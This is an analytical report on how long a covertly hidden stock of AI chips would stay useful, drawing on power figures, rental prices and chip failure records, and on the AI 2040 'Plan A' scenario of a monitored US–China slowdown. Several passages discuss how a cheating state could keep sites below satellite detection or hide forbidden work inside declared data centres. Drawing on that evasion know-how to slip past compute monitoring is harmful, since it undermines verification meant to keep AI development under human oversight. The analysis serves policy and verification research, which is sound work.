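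Shavit's run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 4,030 H100s or 12,900 A100s a year at full speed. IFP puts the maximum power of an eight-chip A100 server at 6.5 kilowatts, so the A100 servers would draw about 10.5 megawatts. About 1,000 Rubin chips could do the run in the same time in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, which implies 2.5 megawatts for this run, so the A100s would need 4.2 times as much power.

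That estimate could be too high or too low. The A100 figure leaves out cooling, and Nvidia's figure relies on power-management software that, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, lets as many as 40% more chips run on the same power supply. If the Rubin chips could do the entire run in 8-bit arithmetic, about 230 would be enough, and the A100s would need roughly 18 times as much electricity.

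For a government running A100s in secret, visibility is more of a problem than the electricity bill. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 12,900 A100s for a year costs about $9 million, whereas renting that many for a year at late-2025 prices would have cost around $155 million. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, satellites can usually detect a 10-megawatt site and are more likely to miss a 2.5-megawatt one. Old chips use more power than new ones for the same work, which makes the work harder to hide, but this matters only if the project has new chips.

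In inference, the penalty for using older chips depends on how quickly the user wants an answer. Ibarra and colleagues compared their measurements of Blackwell Ultra with CoreWeave's results for Rubin. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had tested a pre-production Rubin machine on DeepSeek's R1 model. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as much text as Blackwell Ultra when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much at around 200. Rubin's lead over Blackwell results from 2025 reached tenfold at 150 tokens per second. Part of that difference comes from software, because engineers had since made the Blackwell machines faster without replacing hardware.

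Nvidia claims much larger gains, up to 30 times for Rubin over Blackwell Ultra on work done by AI agents. Such multiples come from the conditions that suit the new chip best. Nvidia had earlier advertised a 30-fold gain for Blackwell over the H200. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to number formats that developers were barely using, 3.5 to the H200s being linked in small groups and 2.5 to Blackwell's higher price, which left a 1.7-fold advantage for the same money. A covert project that can leave jobs running overnight doesn't need fast replies, so the smaller multiples are the relevant ones.

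### Rents, contracts and retirement dates

Newer chips have outperformed the A100 since 2022, but customers still pay to use it. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that the company had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also reports him saying that pricing for earlier generations is "at or above where it was years ago". When a contract for a batch of H100s expired in 2025, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully in use.

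Both companies profit when investors trust old chips to keep earning, which makes their remarks somewhat less reliable, but rental data support them. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that sells price data, tracked cloud companies that rent out chips on demand. Between March and September 2026, the share of their A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though the number on offer grew by 13%, and the price rose by 20%. Ornn also estimates that the hourly price of an A100 on a five-year contract is 80% of the price for one month, against 60% for the H100 and 44% for the H200. Such a contract would end when the A100 model is more than eleven years old. Nobody has offered to trade at these estimated long-term prices, and the occupancy figure leaves out any A100s that their owners have scrapped.

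Ornn also calculated the cost of producing a million tokens with chips rented at September 2026 prices. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, the A100 was the cheapest chip at $0.12, below Blackwell's B200 at $0.15 and the H100 at $0.27. On an older model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, the B200 was much cheaper, at $0.16 against $0.28 for the A100. The A100 did well largely because its rent is low, and its order relative to the H100 on the first model is uncertain because the two results come from different software set-ups. For the present question, it is enough that a chip launched in 2020 is competitive at all.

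Earlier Nvidia chips give an idea of how long a chip can stay in use after newer ones outperform it. Microsoft withdrew its P100 servers from its Azure cloud in 2023, about seven years after Nvidia launched the chip, and most of its V100 servers in September 2025, about eight years after launch. Other companies still rented out V100s in December 2025, when IFP listed a median rent of $3.76 an hour for a server of eight, about $0.47 per chip.

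The 2026 market is strong partly because computing power is scarce. Companies want more than they can build, and many cannot quickly get enough electricity for new data centres, so they keep old ones full. A glut of new chips could push A100 rents down sharply. An agreement that restricted chip production would have the opposite effect by making every existing chip scarcer.

Company accounts are a worse guide than rents. Firms spread a server's price over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation, and large cloud companies have lately assumed five or six years. A longer period lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit, so managers have a motive to choose one. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation in this way by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued from the pace of new releases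 and did not show that the old chips were standing idle.

Firms that use similar equipment also assume different useful lives for it. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its to five and a half. Both figures are accounting estimates, so a chip's performance does not change when its book value reaches zero, and a chip may break with three years left on its schedule.

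### Four years at the frontier

Developers stop training their best models on a chip well before they stop using it. IFP's average of about four years for frontier training fits the A100 quite well. In the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, the V100 supplied more than 90% of computing power between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and by July 2024 the H100 supplied more than half of the total. That was about four years after the A100's launch and about two years after the H100 outperformed it.

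The H100 and H200 have lasted at least as well. In December 2025, a year after Blackwell's launch, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on those two chips, and no published model was known to have been trained on Blackwells.

A chip generation leaves the frontier in large part because the frontier moves. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the speed per chip. An A100 cluster that kept its size would have fallen behind even if Nvidia had never released another chip, because competitors were building larger clusters. The four-year average indicates when a hidden stock would fall behind developers who are free to expand, but it gives little indication of when the stock could no longer complete a run of a fixed size, such as Shavit's.

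### Commercial and strategic obsolescence

IFP's rental prices from December 2025 show roughly how much more a company could earn from the same electricity with newer chips. The last column below divides each server's hourly rent by its maximum power.

| Server with eight chips | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Rent per kilowatt per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $3.76 | 3.5 kW | $1.07 |
| A100 | $11.00 | 6.5 kW | $1.69 |
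| H200 | $22.58 | 10.2 kW | $2.21 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $35.40 | 14.3 kW | $2.48 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | $41.24 | 15.1 kW | $2.73 |

A B300 server earned 1.6 times as much rent per kilowatt as an A100 server. An A100 server rented for 27% of the price of a B300 server, which is close to its share of the B300 server's memory bandwidth (25%) and about twice its share of the B300 server's 16-bit operations per second. Customers therefore seem to have valued these machines largely for inference.

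A company that replaces its A100s also has to buy the B300s. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning a Blackwell Ultra chip at $2.31 an hour for the largest buyers. After subtracting that cost for its eight chips, the new server earns about $1.51 per kilowatt. A paid-off A100 server earns $1.69 per kilowatt before electricity and upkeep. The two figures are about equal, so at those prices a company short of power had little reason to scrap its A100s, and a company with power to spare had even less. IFP, using Epoch AI's data for 41 training clusters, attributes only about 10% of a cluster's cost to energy. At that share, a paid-off cluster that uses 4.3 times the electricity of a new one would still cost less than half as much to run as the new one costs to buy and run.

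An A100 becomes commercially obsolete when rents fall so far, or its power connection becomes so valuable, that its owner has a better use for the site. For a covert project whose only alternative is no chip, the A100's work need only be worth the cost of running it. Electricity for an A100 costs about 8 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and customers paid about $1.38 an hour to rent one in late 2025. If the work is worth that rent, electricity would have to cost about 17 times as much before the chip was not worth switching on, leaving aside repairs and staff.

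Strategic obsolescence, when a chip no longer serves the purpose a state hid it for, comes later and for different reasons. It may never come if the aim is fixed. If the aim is to match rivals, using an older generation mostly just costs more, at least for a while. IFP estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters equal to the best American Blackwell clusters for about 50% more, and expected the Chinese government to cover part of the difference. But IFP assumed the developers could buy as many H200s as they wanted, whereas a hidden stock cannot grow.

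New chips can still displace old ones inside a covert project when electricity limits how many it can run. A site kept to one megawatt to avoid attention could power about 1,230 A100s, equal to about 390 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The same megawatt would run 400 Rubin chips, equal to about 1,600 H100s. A project that had chips of different ages, and more than it dared to power, would leave the oldest switched off, making them obsolete in practice.

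Nvidia also eventually stops supporting its old chips. It ended full driver support for the P100 and V100 generations in late 2025 and plans to stop security updates in October 2028. A project that keeps its machines off the internet can keep using the old software, but its engineers would have to adapt new models to the old chips themselves.

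## How fast chips break: records from Titan, Summit, Delta and Meta's Llama 3 run

An accelerator that no longer receives software updates can keep working until its hardware fails. The earlier example assumed that 1% of a hidden stock fails each year, but published rates range from below 0.4% to above 20%. Some machines are more reliable than others, but much of the range comes from what engineers chose to count. A company training a model counts every fault that stops the run, even if a restart clears it. A computing centre may count only the chips it removes for good, which are the only failures that would shrink a hidden stock.

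### Titan: two quiet years, then a defect

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the Titan supercomputer from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X accelerators, one in each computing node. Titan's records are the fullest public account of a large accelerator fleet from installation to shutdown. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that Titan completed only 92 to 93% of its work in an early 14-day stress test that required 95%.

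After that, the accelerators failed about once every seven days (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018, *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). The laboratory had projected one failure a day. One failure a week among 18,688 accelerators is a rate of 0.3% a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015 and peaked 3.5 years into Titan's service at 12 nodes a day, a pace that would take out 23% of the nodes in a year.

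Engineers from the laboratory, Nvidia and Cray, which built the computer, traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the chip. The chip itself was sound, but the faulty part was hard to repair, so the laboratory had to replace whole cards. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, but the laboratory still obtained about 9,500 replacements by July 2017, some found by suppliers and some newly made. To choose which cards to replace, it used an Nvidia model based on each card's age, position and exposure to heat. The model was more than 90% accurate when failures were at their worst.

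The 9,188 older cards that stayed in the machine kept failing at about five a day, or 20% a year. The 9,500 newer ones failed at about one a day, or 4% a year.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, followed 19,319 cards that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 through an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 because the host computer lost its connection to the card. Failures clustered at around 3.5 years, and the memory errors had a second peak later. The 22% probably understates how prone the cards were to failure, because the laboratory removed thousands as a precaution before they failed.

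### Summit and Delta: few chips lost under moderate load

Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, used 27,756 of Nvidia's V100s. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined its memory errors from January 2020 to May 2022. The V100 can correct a single flipped bit in a word of memory, but if two bits flip it can only detect the error, and the job stops. The study found 295 of these double-bit errors on 112 chips, so about 0.17% of the chips were affected per year. Thirty-three chips had repeated errors, typically within a day of the previous one, and the operators withdrew 11 of them. Summit may have lost more chips to other faults, since the study covered only memory.

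Summit's monthly number of double-bit errors stayed steady, so by its third year there had been no wave like Titan's. But its chips were lightly used. Most jobs that requested accelerators never used them, and the chips' long-run average power clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, against a maximum of 300.

The replacement rates for the A100 and H100, the two chips that matter most here, come from Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Operators replaced four A100s, which would not start, and two H100s, whose memory had failed beyond repair. That is 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%.

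Six chips are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Allowing for chance, the A100's true rate on Delta could be between 0.1% and 0.9%, and the H100's between 0.1% and 3%. The apparent ranking of the two chips may also be wrong, because *TrainMover* (2024) cites a report that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s.

Delta's logs also contain 14,821 critical errors on the A100s, about 3,700 for every chip replaced. Most were memory-management errors, which can come from faulty user programs as well as faulty hardware. Even a hardware fault seldom ruins a chip. In one case a double-bit error on an H100 crashed a user's job, and operators had to clear the server of jobs and reset the chip, which then swapped the bad row of memory for a spare one. The server was out of use for 19 hours, but the chip did not have to be replaced.

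### Meta counts interruptions

Meta's figures look far worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over a 54-day stretch of pretraining, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78% of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) says the run used 16,384 H100s and attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to the processors and the links between them, and 17.2% to the chips' main memory. Together these come to about 198 interruptions, or eight a year per hundred chips. Counting every kind of accelerator fault, which Meta puts at 58.7% of the total, raises the rate to ten.

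The figure of nine a year per hundred chips counts interruptions to training, so it doesn't mean that 9% of chips die each year. The chips in a large pretraining run work in step, so a fault in one of them stops the whole job. Engineers then restart it from the last saved copy, sometimes with the same chip back in place after a reset. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips in which numerical errors stopped training 37 times. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven host machines.

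That run had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. If each server held eight chips, processor and main-memory faults stopped it about three times a year per hundred chips, well under half the Llama 3 rate. Meta attributes the improvement to fixes for particular faults and quicker isolation of malfunctioning chips, so how often a run stops depends partly on its operators. *TrainMover* cites another Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. That is more than five times the Llama 3 run's failure rate per chip.

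The table converts the records to the same unit, events a year per hundred chips, but the events themselves differ.

| Record | Chips | What the rate counts | Events a year per 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, first two years | 18,688 K20X | Failures | 0.3 |
| Titan, at the peak | 18,688 K20X | Nodes lost | 23 |
| Titan, after replacement, newer cards | 9,500 K20X | Node failures | 4 |
| Titan, after replacement, older cards | 9,188 K20X | Node failures | 20 |
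| Summit, 2020–2022 | 27,756 V100 | Chips with a double-bit error | 0.17 |
| Delta, 895 days | 448 A100 | Chips replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, 895 days | 448 A100 | Critical errors logged | 1,350 |
| Delta, 146 days | 608 H100 | Chips replaced | 0.82 |
| Llama 3, 54 days | 16,384 H100 | Interruptions from processor and main-memory faults | 8 |
| Meta's later run | About 32,000 | Interruptions from processor and main-memory faults | 3 |

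### What breaks

Memory is the weak point of recent chips. In Meta's later run it caused 22.9% of interruptions, more than any other component. On Delta, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s' larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes per chip, compared with 40 on the A100s. Both models have 512 spare memory rows per chip to replace bad ones. Once a chip has used all of these, further errors keep stopping jobs, and Delta's operators replace chips that repeatedly fail this way.

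A chip warms when a job starts and cools when it ends. The materials around it expand and contract by different amounts, which strains its joints and contacts. Delta's A100s dropped off their servers' internal networks ten times in 895 days. Cui and colleagues say this fault often comes from a loose connection or from contacts that fail after repeated heating and cooling.

Electrical parts fail too. On Titan, the two common types of failure were both typical signs of a failing resistor on the card. On Summit, double-bit errors tended to follow sharp swings in power. In the 15 minutes before an error, the gap between a chip's highest and lowest power draw was on average 33 watts wider than at other times.

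Researchers disagree about whether steady heat makes chips fail. Nvidia's analysis of Titan identified heat as the main contributor to failures, and cards at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those lower down. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) also linked reliability to how well the machine shed heat. But Oles and colleagues found no significant link with high temperatures on Summit, and *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) found no strong link between A100 memory errors and temperature, power or utilisation on three supercomputers. These findings may be compatible, because Titan's weakness was a part on the card that heat made worse, while the later studies looked at memory. Summit also cooled its chips with water, so it offers little evidence about a hot, badly ventilated room.

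Engineers often expect failures to follow a "bathtub curve", with many at the start, few in the middle and more again as parts wear out. Titan's failures roughly fit this curve, with solder trouble in the first months and a wave of failures after the second year. Early failures can also appear when a new chip first does hard work, because heavy training can bring out defects that factory stress tests would miss (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). A state that hid chips straight from the factory would therefore lose some of them early on. If it had used them for a year first, it would already have weeded out many of the bad ones.

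### Survival after five and ten years

If the same fraction of the working chips fails each year, the number left follows from one formula:

fraction still working = (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

The table applies it to the 100,000 hidden H100e from the earlier example. The last column gives the time those chips would need, at full speed, to complete Shavit's run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. The run takes 14.7 days if no chips have failed.

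| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Shavit's run after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100s replaced on Delta | 98% | 96% | 15 days |
| 1% | Earlier example, close to H100s replaced on Delta | 95% | 90% | 16 days |
| 4% | Titan's newer cards | 82% | 66% | 22 days |
| 9% | Llama 3, if every accelerator fault that stopped the run killed a chip | 62% | 39% | 38 days |
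| 20% | Titan's older cards after the replacement | 33% | 11% | 137 days |

The 9% row counts every accelerator fault that interrupted Meta's run as a dead chip, so it overstates how often H100s of that age fail. Even at that rate, the stock would take more than seven years to halve, and after ten years it could still finish the run in under six weeks. Chips also break slowly compared with algorithmic progress, which has historically cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A 9% annual failure rate would take almost 12 years to cut the stock to a third.

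The weakest assumption is that chips fail at a constant rate. Someone who measured Titan's failures in 2014 would have found a rate of about 0.3% a year and forecast that 98% or more of the cards would last five years. If a stock of chips failed at 0.3% a year for two and a half years and then at 20% a year, 57% would be left after five years and 19% after ten. Delta's A100 record covers almost exactly two and a half years, so it could have ended before a defect like Titan's appeared.

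Such a defect may be rare. One faulty part on one product caused Titan's wave of failures, and A100s that customers still rent in 2026 are older than Titan's chips were when the failures struck. But a defect of that kind affects every chip of the same model at about the same time, so a hidden stock of one model could lose most of its computing power within a few years. A stock of several generations, like the one smugglers have built up in China, spreads the risk.

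### Repairs without the manufacturer

Oak Ridge depended on Nvidia at each stage of repairing Titan. Nvidia helped find the defect, predicted which cards would fail and supplied cards of a model it no longer sold. A covert project would not have this help, and Nvidia already refuses to service smuggled clusters.

A project could use some of its own chips as spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 accelerators in 60 servers, with four more servers, holding 32 chips, in reserve. The run had hardware problems almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a reserve server and restarted from a saved copy. If nobody could buy or repair anything, the reserve would cover about eight months of losses if the 512 chips failed at 9% a year, or about six years at 1%.

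Swapping chips between servers matters because Nvidia sells most of them in servers of eight. Without swaps, at a failure rate of 1% a year, only about two thirds of the servers would have all eight chips working after five years. At 9% a year, only about 2% of the servers would, although 62% of the chips would still work. Technicians who can move chips between servers can fill most of the gaps. Without that skill, the project would have to run many servers with some chips missing, which is awkward for large training jobs but tolerable for small ones and for inference.

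Power supplies, fans, network switches and cables age too. About a fifth of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run came from hardware other than accelerators or from unplanned maintenance of the host machines. Many of these parts can be bought openly, though large orders might attract notice. Cooling is harder to improvise. Oversized cooling equipment can reveal a site, so a covert operator has a reason to install too little and run the chips hot. Titan's defective cards failed soonest when they ran hot.

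A damaged chip may return wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54-day Llama 3 record to this problem, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta sometimes needed several days to find the source. A small team with old chips and no help from Nvidia could waste weeks training a model with faulty calculations.

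Other conditions favour the hidden stock. A small cluster stops less often than a large one, because it has fewer chips to fail. At the Llama 3 rate, a job on 1,000 H100s would stop about once every two days, and one on 100 chips about once every three weeks. The operator could also keep faulty chips that a computing centre would discard and use them for work that needs only one chip.

Titan's managers used a similar method to protect large jobs. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of the older cards would fail every 11 hours on average, and one on 4,000 newer cards every 57 hours. They changed the scheduling software to give large jobs more of the reliable cards and small jobs more of the others. In simulation, this raised the reliable hours going to large jobs by 33%.

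Light use probably helps too. Oles and colleagues found that Summit's chips became more prone to memory errors the more they had worked. But 72 of the 166 errors that the researchers treated as independent occurred on chips that the current job was not using. Allowing for how much time chips spent idle, an error was about 1.7 times as likely on a chip in use as on an idle one. Storing chips unpowered should avoid most of this wear, but the four records cover only installed machines, so they cannot confirm it.

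### Beyond the sixth year

The best long record comes from Titan, whose Nvidia chips were designed more than a decade ago and have 6 gigabytes of a different kind of memory from the A100 and H100. *SSH-Net* (2026) still uses data from its 19,319 cards to test a neural network that predicts when hardware will fail. For the A100 and H100, the public evidence is 895 days at half load, 146 days at less than half, and Meta's short records at nearly full load. Blackwell and Rubin, which draw two to six times the A100's power, have no comparable record.

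In a 2026 blog post, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts a claim, attributed to a Google engineer, that data-centre accelerators last about three years. He cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and a February 2026 remark by Amazon's cloud chief that the company had never retired an A100 server. He also mentions an academic cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its accelerators in six years, or at most 3.7% a year.

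The two company statements show that accelerators can last more than three years, but not what share of them do. Google may still have a few of its oldest chips or nearly all of them, and Amazon can keep a server in service by replacing its chips. No public record gives a failure rate for any modern accelerator beyond its sixth year at full load. The oldest A100s reached that age only in 2026, and large cloud companies, which know how many they have had to replace, do not appear to have published the number.

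## AI 2040's Plan A: a hidden stock while declared computing power keeps growing

Under most recorded failure rates, a hidden stock would take many years to lose half its chips, so any argument that the baseline error will fade sooner relies on growth in the declared stock. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes the fullest argument of this kind in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres, but both keep building them.

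AI 2040 predicts that without a deal, companies would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, in about 2030. Under Plan A it arrives in 2040. Chip factories send their output only to registered data centres, which the other country's inspectors can audit. Companies publish their research methods. The two governments set a ceiling on AI ability and raise it together until the mid-2030s. They then hold it at roughly the level of top human experts, while AIs of that level work on making superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

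### From diverted chips to a covert project

AI 2040's Plan A models what would happen if one side cheated. In its main case, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins and does it competently, while the United States competently tries to stop it. The paper estimates that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, or roughly 0.5% of the world's total, which implies that some 300 million H100e exist when the deal starts. The paper suggests that an American project could probably hide a similar share, though it examines that case less closely.

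Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), in which the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips and miss 1.5%. That 1.5% is near the top of the interval, which fits his assumption that China cheats as much as it can. Missing only 1.5% would still be demanding by present standards. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world total, so for the model to hold, China would have to declare, or investigators find, most smuggled chips.

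One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. This is a third of the median stock. However, the median leaves out the chance that the Americans find the chips later, which AI 2040 treats as a separate step.

Half a million H100e would be hard to hide in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100e, so the project would need at least five sites. Together they would draw about 500 megawatts at the H100's efficiency. About 57,000 Rubin chips would match that computing power and draw 140 megawatts. Chinese chips would need far more electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI capacity at about 11% by power and about 5% in H100e.

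Inspectors have other leads besides heat and electricity. Scher and Thiergart suggest following the money a covert project spends on chips and data-centre components, and keeping track of the few hundred to few thousand people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip production. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group for finding covert projects. Plan A also expresses hope for new tools, including reliable lie detectors, which one author thinks are about two thirds likely to exist once AI matches top human experts.

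The Plan A team estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, a figure one member gave in a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario. Another member puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to respond, at around 20%. The two figures measure different events, but the gap between them is also a fair indication of how uncertain the model is. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the team calls the model a current best guess and asks for more research on it.

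### Ten years for one year's work

Many readers doubted the model's estimate of how fast the covert project would progress. One reader calculated that the project in the Chinese branch reaches expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later. But the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes full effect in 2030. The reader asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when every company must publish its methods.

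AI 2040's Plan A replies that computing power largely determines the speed of AI research, because researchers, whether human or AI, have to run experiments. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research before the deal, and the covert project would have 200 times less computing power than that. Plan A expects the covert project to have about 30 times less than each leading company had before the deal.

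If speed were proportional to computing power, one year's work would take 30 years. The authors assume a weaker relationship. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, cites their estimate in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*: ten times the computing power makes the final sprint to superintelligence about five times as fast. As a formula:

relative speed = (relative computing power)^0.7

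With a thirtieth of the computing power, research would run at about one eleventh of the speed, so a year's work would take about 11 years. This applies the rule only roughly, because the full model also includes leaked methods and improvements in the project's own AIs, but it shows how a figure of "ten years or more" can arise.

By the same rule, a larger baseline error would shorten the delay. If 500,000 hidden H100e meant a delay of ten years, then 1.5 million, the authors' median before later detection, would mean less than five. The covert project would then reach superintelligence around the mid-2030s, before the declared projects had finished their safety research. Growth in the declared stock doesn't change this, because the covert project's speed depends on its own chips and methods.

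Chip failures would slow a covert project. One commenter supposed that most accelerators fail after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that needs ten, but recorded failure rates vary, and the delay would vary with them. If a project would take ten years with no failures, and its speed follows the formula as chips fail, it would take 10.4 years at a failure rate of 1% a year and about 16 at 9%. At 20%, the rate of Titan's older cards, it would never finish, because the chips would wear out with less than two thirds of the work done. Failures therefore matter more to a long covert project than to a single training run, which even a badly depleted stock could finish.

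AI 2040 also expects monitors to notice if the covert project uses the expert-level AIs legally sold in the 2030s for secret AI research. The trained models would sit in guarded data centres, so the project would have to steal one or train its own. If the monitoring failed, the project could have the legal AIs do much of its thinking on the other side's chips, and the calculation above would be too reassuring.

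### How fast the declared stock would have to grow

The scenario's growth before the deal looks plausible. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so reaching 200 million by the start of 2029 requires growth of about 2.15 times a year. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, or 1.65 times a year. Multiplying that by the yearly efficiency gain that Pilz and colleagues measured, 1.34, gives 2.2 times a year, slightly more than the scenario requires.

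This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Europe 2031 draws heavily on an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project. However, Europe 2031 also checks its forecast against chip supply. About 700 of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips should exist by 2031, and half of their capacity would be enough to make 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. Electricity may be a tighter limit. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the largest AI supercomputer of mid-2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

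AI 2040's Plan A assumes much faster growth after the deal. The declared stock grows by a factor of five each year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of between 1.3 and 2 each year until 2040. Europe 2031 estimates that the annual growth factor was 3.4 in the past and is 2.2 now, and expects it to fall to 1.25 by 2031 as chip production runs into bottlenecks. Plan A avoids this slowdown because AIs and robots build new factories and power plants, and the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33. Some readers objected that robots will take far longer to master such work.

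The table below shows how each assumption affects a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e. It starts with 200 million declared H100e in 2030 and assumes 1% of the hidden chips fail each year.

| Growth of the declared stock after 2030 | Hidden share in 2033 | Hidden share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's assumptions | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
| 1.25 times a year | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| None | 0.24% | 0.23% |

Under Plan A's assumptions, the declared stock grows about 10,000-fold by 2040, to some two trillion H100e, making the hidden stock negligible by comparison. Even if the declared stock grew only 25% a year, with no improvement in efficiency, the hidden share would fall to about a tenth of its starting value in ten years.

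The hidden stock's smaller share of computing power protects other countries from being overpowered. One of the authors conceded that 100,000 hidden accelerators would give a country little geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might matter a great deal if the world had shut AI development down. Under Plan A, a cheating country would face rivals with expert-level AIs, robot industries and thousands of times its computing power.

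That reassurance is limited because Plan A caps the ability of the declared projects' best models from the mid-2030s, while their computing power keeps growing. A covert project ignores the cap, so it can narrow the gap in ability even as its share of the world's chips falls sharply. Alexander concludes that the two governments must get what they want from the deal before the covert project's decade or more is up. On this account, a larger hidden stock would make that deadline earlier.

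As declared computing power grows, the error in the starting count matters less, but forbidden work becomes easier to hide inside declared data centres. By 2033 the declared stock would be about 20 billion H100e. One reader quotes the plan's verification standard as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of computing power. If that were still the standard in 2033, the remaining 0.1% would be 20 million H100e, forty times the original hidden stock. These chips would be in known buildings, so a cheat would have to disguise the forbidden work. The team acknowledges that, as the total grows, inspectors must account for a larger percentage of it to rule out the same amount of secret computing.

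### Chips stay put and methods leak

AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, such as new model designs, training recipes and data. Under Plan A, regulators try to make most progress come from computing power, because a covert project can use any method a company has published but cannot copy its chips.

One of the developers of Plan A has estimated how much progress would reach covert projects under three sets of rules. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from computing power. Progress from computing power can escape too, if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The estimates fit a simple formula:

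leaked progress = (share from methods × fraction of methods leaked) + (share from computing power × fraction of weights leaked)

| Rules on research | Methods leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all methods | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors release approved findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
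| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Plan A prefers the first row, and accepts the larger leak so that outside scientists can check whether companies are training AI safely. Shifting progress towards chips makes that leak smaller. If only a fifth of progress came from methods, full publication would leak about 21% of the total instead of 38%. These percentages are one person's judgement, but the shift would still reduce the leak as long as methods leak more easily than weights.

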